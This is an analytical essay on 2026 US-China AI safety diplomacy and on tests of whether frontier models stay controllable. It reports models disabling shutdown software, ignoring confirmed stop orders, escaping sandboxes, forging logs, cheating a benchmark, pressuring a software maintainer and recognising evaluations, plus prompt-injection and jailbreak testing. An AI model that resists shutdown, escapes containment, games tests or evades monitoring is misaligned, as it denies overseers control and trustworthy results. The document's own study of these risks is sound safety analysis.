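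Critics see WAICO as a rival to Western institutions. Hajdari reports that China is staffing it from its own ministries, which makes the organization's independence doubtful. Yet China has also worked within Western-led forums. At Britain's 2023 summit, both China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

### The September agreement

Talks with Washington matter more for frontier AI, because the two countries have most of the leading laboratories. Their governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024. China-US Focus (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement. The next meeting took place more than two years later.

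Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Laurie Chen's Reuters report *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026), by September Chinese officials saw the talks as one of the main results they wanted from Xi's return visit. The Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks by AI. They had also suggested asking laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share information.

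Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met the weekend before the summit, and the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent praised the meeting (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The leaders reached their agreement a few days later, and each government published its own version. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two AI passages side by side.

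| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
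| Pace of development | Nothing | Nothing |

The texts are so similar that the two sides probably negotiated them line by line. The difference in name has little practical effect, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The omissions are more important. Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

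Each side then described the agreement in its own way. Foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That wording does not obviously cover a system that acts against everyone's wishes, although the incident channel could. Wang also said the countries should build on their strengths "rather than guard against each other", which in Chinese diplomacy is a complaint about export controls.

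Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That condition rules out much of what China wants from WAICO and the United Nations. But the two governments are closer on regulation than this dispute suggests. In early September China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement among G20 countries that discourages AI-specific rules, although China has had such rules since 2022.

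### The ambassador's account

ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports on a Newsweek interview with Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington. Xie said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue around the time of the visit, that another round would follow in November, and that they "need to jointly install guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race".

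Xie named no speed limit or threshold at which anyone would use the "brakes", though the word sounds like an offer to slow down. Ding Xuexiang also used it in Davos, where he said brakes let a driver accelerate with confidence. Xie described the ideal relationship as a race in which the two countries keep catching up with one another.

Xie also cited the July break-in at Hugging Face to defend open models. An open-weight model from Zhipu had helped to contain the OpenAI agents responsible, and Xie took this as proof that openness does not "create insecurity". The incident supports the argument that open models can help defenders, but it is only one case.

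### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an American committee on relations with China that he expected the two sides to use the coming talks in Shenzhen to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Xie, who spoke at the same dinner, called for cooperation and careful handling of differences, while the details on AI came from Bessent. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

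Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation to hold the technology back. Three days before the meeting, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

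Bessent reported a more specific result on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. Under the narrower wording, an AI system could still choose targets in a small operation by itself. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

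It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The known results are the military understanding, which so far rests on American accounts, and the leaders' general statements about guardrails. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### An illustrative incident

The following invented example makes it easier to judge the value of the incident channel. It resembles the July break-in, in which Laurie Chen reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part and forged logs to try to hide their activity.

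Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. The agent gets out of its test environment, rents servers in Virginia and Singapore through a stolen account, and starts breaking into other computers to gain more computing power. At two in the morning in Beijing, it disables the software that runs the cranes at a Chinese port. Half an hour later, an American hospital group loses its patient records. Chinese engineers trace the port attack to Virginia, but neither they nor the Americans know what happened in the other country.

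To Beijing, this looks like an American attack on Chinese infrastructure. Xiao (2026) warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a government in this position may have too little time and information to tell an accident from an attack, and may retaliate. With a working channel, a Chinese official could ask about the servers in Virginia within the first hour, and an American official could reply that the same servers are attacking a hospital. They could then exchange server addresses and the name of the stolen account so that network operators in both countries can block them. Each side could also promise not to retaliate for the next 12 hours.

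But someone has to decide to make the call. The American company may notice at midnight that its agent is missing, two hours before the port loses its cranes. Under the American proposal for a national security threshold, officials might wait until they knew of serious damage, when a warning would be less useful. With a very low threshold, officials who receive 50 alerts a week will stop reading them carefully.

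The Chinese official also has to believe the answer, and "It was a rogue AI" would be a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate, and assumes that Washington would certainly blame a rogue AI if that were true and would do so 60% of the time if the attack were deliberate. The message then lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack only to 37.5% (0.30 out of 0.80). If the message comes with evidence that Washington could fake only 10% of the time after a deliberate attack, the estimate falls to about 9% (0.05 out of 0.55).

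Such evidence is hard to provide because the agent may have forged the logs, and genuine logs could reveal the company's secrets or how American intelligence monitors networks. The two governments would have to agree in advance on what to share and who may examine it.

Finally, an alert alone would not stop the agent. The company would have to cut off the model, a cloud provider would have to close the servers in Virginia, and authorities in Singapore would have to deal with the rest. If the agent ran on a copy of an open-weight model, no developer could switch it off. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two months after the agreement, official statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. According to Xiao, companies and universities have most of the expertise on frontier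 AI, while governments have the authority. An official who answers at two in the morning may lack both the technical knowledge to assess the alert and the power to order a shutdown.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for alerts and review each incident afterwards. They modeled it on the forum where the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. Xiao proposes starting smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

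### Can these steps replace a slowdown?

Supporters make a good case that modest steps reduce some dangers without a pause. A communication channel makes mistaken retaliation less likely and helps engineers contain an attack sooner. Samm Sacks, who expected limited results from the talks, told Laurie Chen that such a channel would be an important starting point. A scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China considers a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic and prefers narrow cooperation, including joint exercises for AI incidents.

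These steps could also lead to stronger ones. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that experts from both governments begin by sharing information on how to assess models, without bargaining over it. They might discuss red lines and limits on releases later, once they trust each other more. The plan's weakness is that trust between governments takes years to build, while Amodei warned of a far more dangerous group of agents in 6 to 12 months.

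Those who want a slowdown can reply that a channel helps only after an incident begins and doesn't address the cause, which is that companies keep building more capable systems before they can control them. If the channel halves the damage from each incident but faster development makes incidents four times as common, total damage still doubles. And if an AI system permanently escaped control, the channel would do very little to limit the damage.

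Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison gives the modest view some support, since Washington and Moscow reduced the risk of accidental war while both were still building weapons. But each leader could order his own forces to stand down, whereas two leaders facing an attack by a rogue agent might be unable to stop it even if both wanted to.

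Exchanging test methods would address the cause of the risk more directly, because a better test could keep a dangerous model from leaving the laboratory. So far, however, Bessent has only said he expected such an exchange, and neither government has promised to hold back a model that fails.

A slowdown would not remove the need for the channel. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already existed, so a pause in training new models would not have stopped them. Two governments that agreed to a slowdown would also need a way to report suspected violations. The channel is worth having with or without a slowdown, so its benefits are not a reason to reject one.

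China may not have ruled out such a limit. Laurie Chen reports that, shortly before the September talks, a blog with ties to state media criticised Anthropic and insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. A blog cannot commit the government, but the two sides could at least discuss equal limits in their new dialogue.

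## Whether the evidence shows that advanced AI can be kept under control

China's case for continuing development depends on known methods being able to keep AI under control as it becomes more capable. Official texts mostly assume that they can, though Framework 3.0 expresses uncertainty about whether human control will keep pace. During 2026, researchers in China, the United States and Britain published tests that provide a rough check of this assumption.

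### What would count as evidence

The steering committee for Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* included Xue Lan and Andrew Yao from China and the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper lists four principles for AI systems in operation: safeguards should keep working while a system runs (runtime assurance), people should be able to stop it (interruptibility) and understand what it is doing (legibility), and somebody should supervise it (human oversight).

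Several findings would support the premise:

- Agents stop when an authorised person tells them to, in ordinary work as well as in tests.
- Safeguards hold against people who try to get round them.
- Operators notice failures early and limit the damage.
- These results stay the same or improve as models become more capable.

The last finding matters most because the premise is about advancing AI. Evidence against the premise would include agents that continue after a confirmed order to stop, and tests that no longer predict how a model behaves in use. A single failure would not refute the premise if engineers could easily fix it. If a model passed a test but had identified it as a possible test, the result would not confirm the premise.

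### What Chinese testers found

In February, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published version 1.5 of its risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which assesses language models for five dangers: cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The last three relate directly to loss of control, which China's compulsory chatbot tests do not cover. Under uncontrolled research, the laboratory studied how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, which it calls "mis-evolution". It also tested countermeasures and reported that they worked, but described them as a preliminary step towards safe deployment.

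The laboratory has mixed interests. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo describes it as a model developer, a government-supported research institution and a commercial operation. A state-backed developer has reasons to conclude that the risks are manageable, but this one chose to look for dangers that no regulator required it to measure.

Concordia AI's monitoring platform, introduced in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, compares models over time. Its first report was for the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia built it because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and occasional outside tests cannot show a trend.

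Concordia calls itself an independent social enterprise, but it works closely with some of the developers whose models it might rate. It ran the biological and chemical tests for the Shanghai laboratory's first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), a guide to releasing open models, had eight contributors, five from Concordia and three from the developer Z.ai (Zhipu). Such cooperation may make Z.ai more careful, but a buyer should not treat Concordia's scores for Z.ai's models as entirely independent.

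The most detailed public test of a Chinese model by a Chinese group came in October. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. Like any young testing organisation, it does stand to gain from publicity.

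When Fangcun warned the model that a shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The model also did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in scenarios that involved blackmail or access to dangerous tools.

These results partly support China's approach. A one-sentence instruction removed most of the resistance, and the newer version was safer than the older ones. However, in a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory after the testers had told it not to interfere. Clear instructions help, but a model may still violate them to finish a task. The model was also the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, in the week after its release, so even a 2% failure rate would produce many failures.

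### Will an agent stop when told to?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question in a larger experiment with Chinese and American models. The researchers work mainly at universities and at MATS, a research training programme, and have no obvious commercial stake in the ranking. One of them, Elliott Thornley, had already published theoretical work on why agents may resist shutdown, so he had a thesis to defend.

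The team took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, cut each recording off at some point, inserted an order to stop and asked a model to respond. The order came in six versions, from a plain "Stop now, please" to a notice that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from its real operator. Seven models, three sets of 50 tasks, six versions and ten cut-off points made 63,000 trials.

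The table gives the share of trials in which the model did not comply. The first two columns of figures cover command-line tasks, with and without the signature check. The last column covers recorded sessions between real developers and an agent, with the check.

| Model | Command-line tasks, with check | Command-line tasks, no check | Real developer sessions, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% |
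| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 23.0% | 0% |

The difference between the first two columns is some of the best evidence for the premise. Authentication is an old security method that takes few resources, and six of the seven models complied much better when orders were authenticated. A model that ignores an unauthenticated order may only be treating it as a possible attack. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding false orders to stop in the files that the agents read. Gemini obeyed 26 of 32 false orders, while Qwen obeyed none. A model that readily obeys its operator's unsigned orders to stop may therefore also obey a saboteur's.

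Even with this method, the models sometimes failed to comply. In the developer sessions, about 61% of non-compliance came after the model had checked the order and received confirmation that it was genuine. Kimi, for example, confirmed one order and then asked for a delay because its finished work was "unsubmitted". Such cases made up less than 1% of all trials in those sessions. The models' stated reasons usually concerned the task rather than their own survival, but the researchers acknowledge that these may not be the real reasons.

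The three Chinese models did worse than the four American ones in both columns with the check, but nationality may not be the cause, because Qwen 3.8 27B is a small model and the comparison includes no American open-weight model. The experiment measures whether an agent complies when told to stop. An operator who controls the computer can end the program even if the agent doesn't comply, but can't do so for copies of an open model on other people's machines.

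### American and British tests of Chinese safeguards

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published the most detailed government tests of Chinese models. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also enforces the export controls on chips. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models reported that they lagged behind American ones in cost and adoption as well as security. Cost and adoption have little to do with safety, but they matter to American competitiveness, in which CAISI also has an interest. However, its recent reports describe their methods and include results that favour Chinese developers.

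CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested whether malicious text in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack agents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, the model resisted them longer than other open models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

The safeguards against misuse were less consistent. CAISI sent 30 requests for hacking help to GLM-5.2 that openly stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when testers added a jailbreak. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that involved writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, without stating a malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. A criminal can therefore get help by leaving out the purpose, although a stricter safeguard would also turn away security engineers who write exploits to test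 their own systems. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its online service, but tested the American models with the safeguards that the public gets. The comparison is therefore unfair to Z.ai's service, but it is realistic for anyone who downloads the model. That person could also remove the model's refusals altogether, so an attacker could achieve at least what these results show. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards, hijacking or hacking ability.

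CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulation had no defenders, so the results are evidence of danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations.

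The two institutes published these findings on 23 July. Four days later, Moonshot released the weights, a step nobody can reverse. The tests found a weakness in time, but no one with the power to hold back the release acted publicly on the findings.

### Models that suspect a test

All these measurements rely on models behaving in tests much as they do in use. Fangcun cautioned that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise when it was being evaluated. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, the same model's reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 39% of the hazardous-task episodes where it returned any reasoning (255 of 660). Two other ways of classifying the same reasoning gave 42% and 40%.

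The model also suspected a test in 31% of harmless control tasks, so it does not detect danger reliably and may suspect a test in ordinary use too. That would be awkward for testers but less alarming than a model that behaves well only when watched. Neither figure shows that suspicion changed what the model did.

The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reports on its news pages scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which appear to come from Neo Research's June tests of Chinese models. The researchers attribute DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment. If they are right, tests of Chinese models have been informative partly because the models were not yet capable enough to recognize them as tests.

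Testers can reduce the problem. Outside judges found that Biyani and colleagues' tests based on real developer sessions were much harder to recognise as tests than those based on benchmarks. Chinese regulators could similarly build tests from records of real services instead of using a fixed question bank.

### Evidence from the strongest models

A country that plans to catch up with the most advanced AI models should also consider how those models behave. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

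A model might carry out such an attack and still answer, if asked, that it would be harmful. The model could therefore score well on a test that consists only of questions, as China's compulsory tests do.

Anthropic published an account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The company was judging its own product, which gives it a reason to play the incident down, but it also wants slower development across the industry, and an alarming incident supports that case. The institute had a reputation to protect, since it was running the test in which the model reached outsiders. Because the safeguards were off, the episode shows what the model was inclined to do, not what an ordinary customer would have seen.

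In December the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that frontier models are becoming more difficult to oversee.

This evidence applies to Western developers as much as Chinese ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also continue to build more capable models while depending on methods that sometimes fail. Amodei's plan for pacing assumes less than Beijing's position does, but it still assumes that safety research can succeed while development continues. American models complied more often in the shutdown experiment, but they are also more capable, so each failure could do more damage.

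### Contained failures and future systems

Most known failures have done little harm. Kimi K3's escape in the summer is typical. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the model reached the internet while Frontier Security, an American start-up, was evaluating it in a British government test environment. It then found the answers to the benchmark and used them. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records no direct harm. Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while the UK AI Security Institute blamed the start-up's configuration of the test. Each explanation suits the party that gave it, and both may be true.

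A defender of the Chinese position can cite such cases as support, because people noticed the problem, found the gap and could close it, much as Framework 3.0 recommends. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) mentions similar breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and none of them led to a lasting loss of control. The July intrusion at Hugging Face was more serious, but people contained that too.

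However, this record is biased because it contains only failures that somebody noticed. Today's agents are also fairly easy to stop once people know about them, because they depend on computers that somebody else controls and are not yet good at hiding for long. A more capable system might not have these limitations, in which case past successes would be little evidence that it could be contained.

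How far anyone can reason from present models to future ones is disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims:

1. Some leading AI systems today resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems probably will too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some of them will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

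The paper questions whether evidence for the first claim supports the third. It examines the most comprehensive study so far, by Schlatter and colleagues. In that study, instructing models to comply with shutdown reduced how often they avoided it to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. The paper argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

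The criticism is sound, because a programming agent that tries to submit its work before it stops is very different from one that would let a catastrophe happen. But doubts about a forecast of disaster do not show that control will last. China's premise is also a prediction about future systems, and it draws on the same tests of present ones. If those tests are too weak to support the pessimists' third claim, they are also too weak to justify confidence in China's premise.

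DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved better in several tests than earlier versions, as one would expect if engineers were making progress. Over the same period, however, models became more likely to recognise tests and harder to oversee. Even if visible behaviour is improving, people are becoming less able to check it, so each good result is somewhat weaker evidence of control than it would have been a year earlier.

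### Does it help China to be behind?

Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December in overall ability and one from February in hacking. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, puts the gap at 3 to 12 months and says China is catching up fast. CNAS presents Chinese AI as a threat to American security and wants Washington to respond, so it has little reason to play down China's progress.

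The gap between Chinese and American models makes it easier, for now, to hold that advanced AI can be kept under control. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploit writing, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. UK AISI and CAISI found that it never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of 41 flaws on average. Chinese regulators can also watch what goes wrong in America and prepare before their own companies' models become as capable.

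They would have to act quickly, since TC260 took about nine months to add a separate section on agents to its framework. A model far behind the frontier can also provide enough knowledge to help someone do harm. CNAS notes that DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, scored 38.6% on a virology test on which the human average was 22.6%.

Safeguards seem to lag further behind than abilities. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking, yet it would help with exploits whenever the user did not state a malicious purpose. Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention. If developers catch up in ability before they catch up in safety, risk will be greatest as the gap in ability closes.

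Being behind in AI does not protect China from other countries' systems either. An American agent that escapes its developer's control can attack a Chinese port or bank, however cautious Chinese developers are. So whether AI stays under control in China depends partly on companies in California, which Chinese standards do not bind.

### Readiness for a real loss of control

The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on interviews by The Guardian, gives two analysts' views on how well governments could respond if prevention failed. Lian Jye Su of the technology research group Omdia thinks China may be better placed than the United States to deal with an AI disaster, because its central government has authority over infrastructure and commercial activity. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautions that neither government appears prepared for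 a genuine loss of control.

The two views are compatible. Authority would help most in the first hours, when someone has to order data centres, telephone companies and cloud providers to disconnect a system, perhaps causing serious disruption for their customers. Beijing could probably give such an order faster than Washington and expect companies to obey it. But officials also need to learn of the incident, know which computers to disconnect and have practised doing it. A company or local official might wait too long to report an incident, because bad news can damage a career in China's system.

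Central authority also ends at the border, so Chinese officials would need foreign help against an agent that had copied itself to servers abroad.

China's plans for AI could make it even harder to decide to shut a model down. Su describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, and the latest Five-Year Plan makes using AI throughout the economy a main development strategy. Local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, and officials urge manufacturers to digitise their work. The more hospitals, factories and payment systems depend on a few models, the more disruption switching one off will cause. Officials who wait for certainty before accepting that disruption may miss the hours when a shutdown would still work, unless they have already decided which services they are willing to interrupt.
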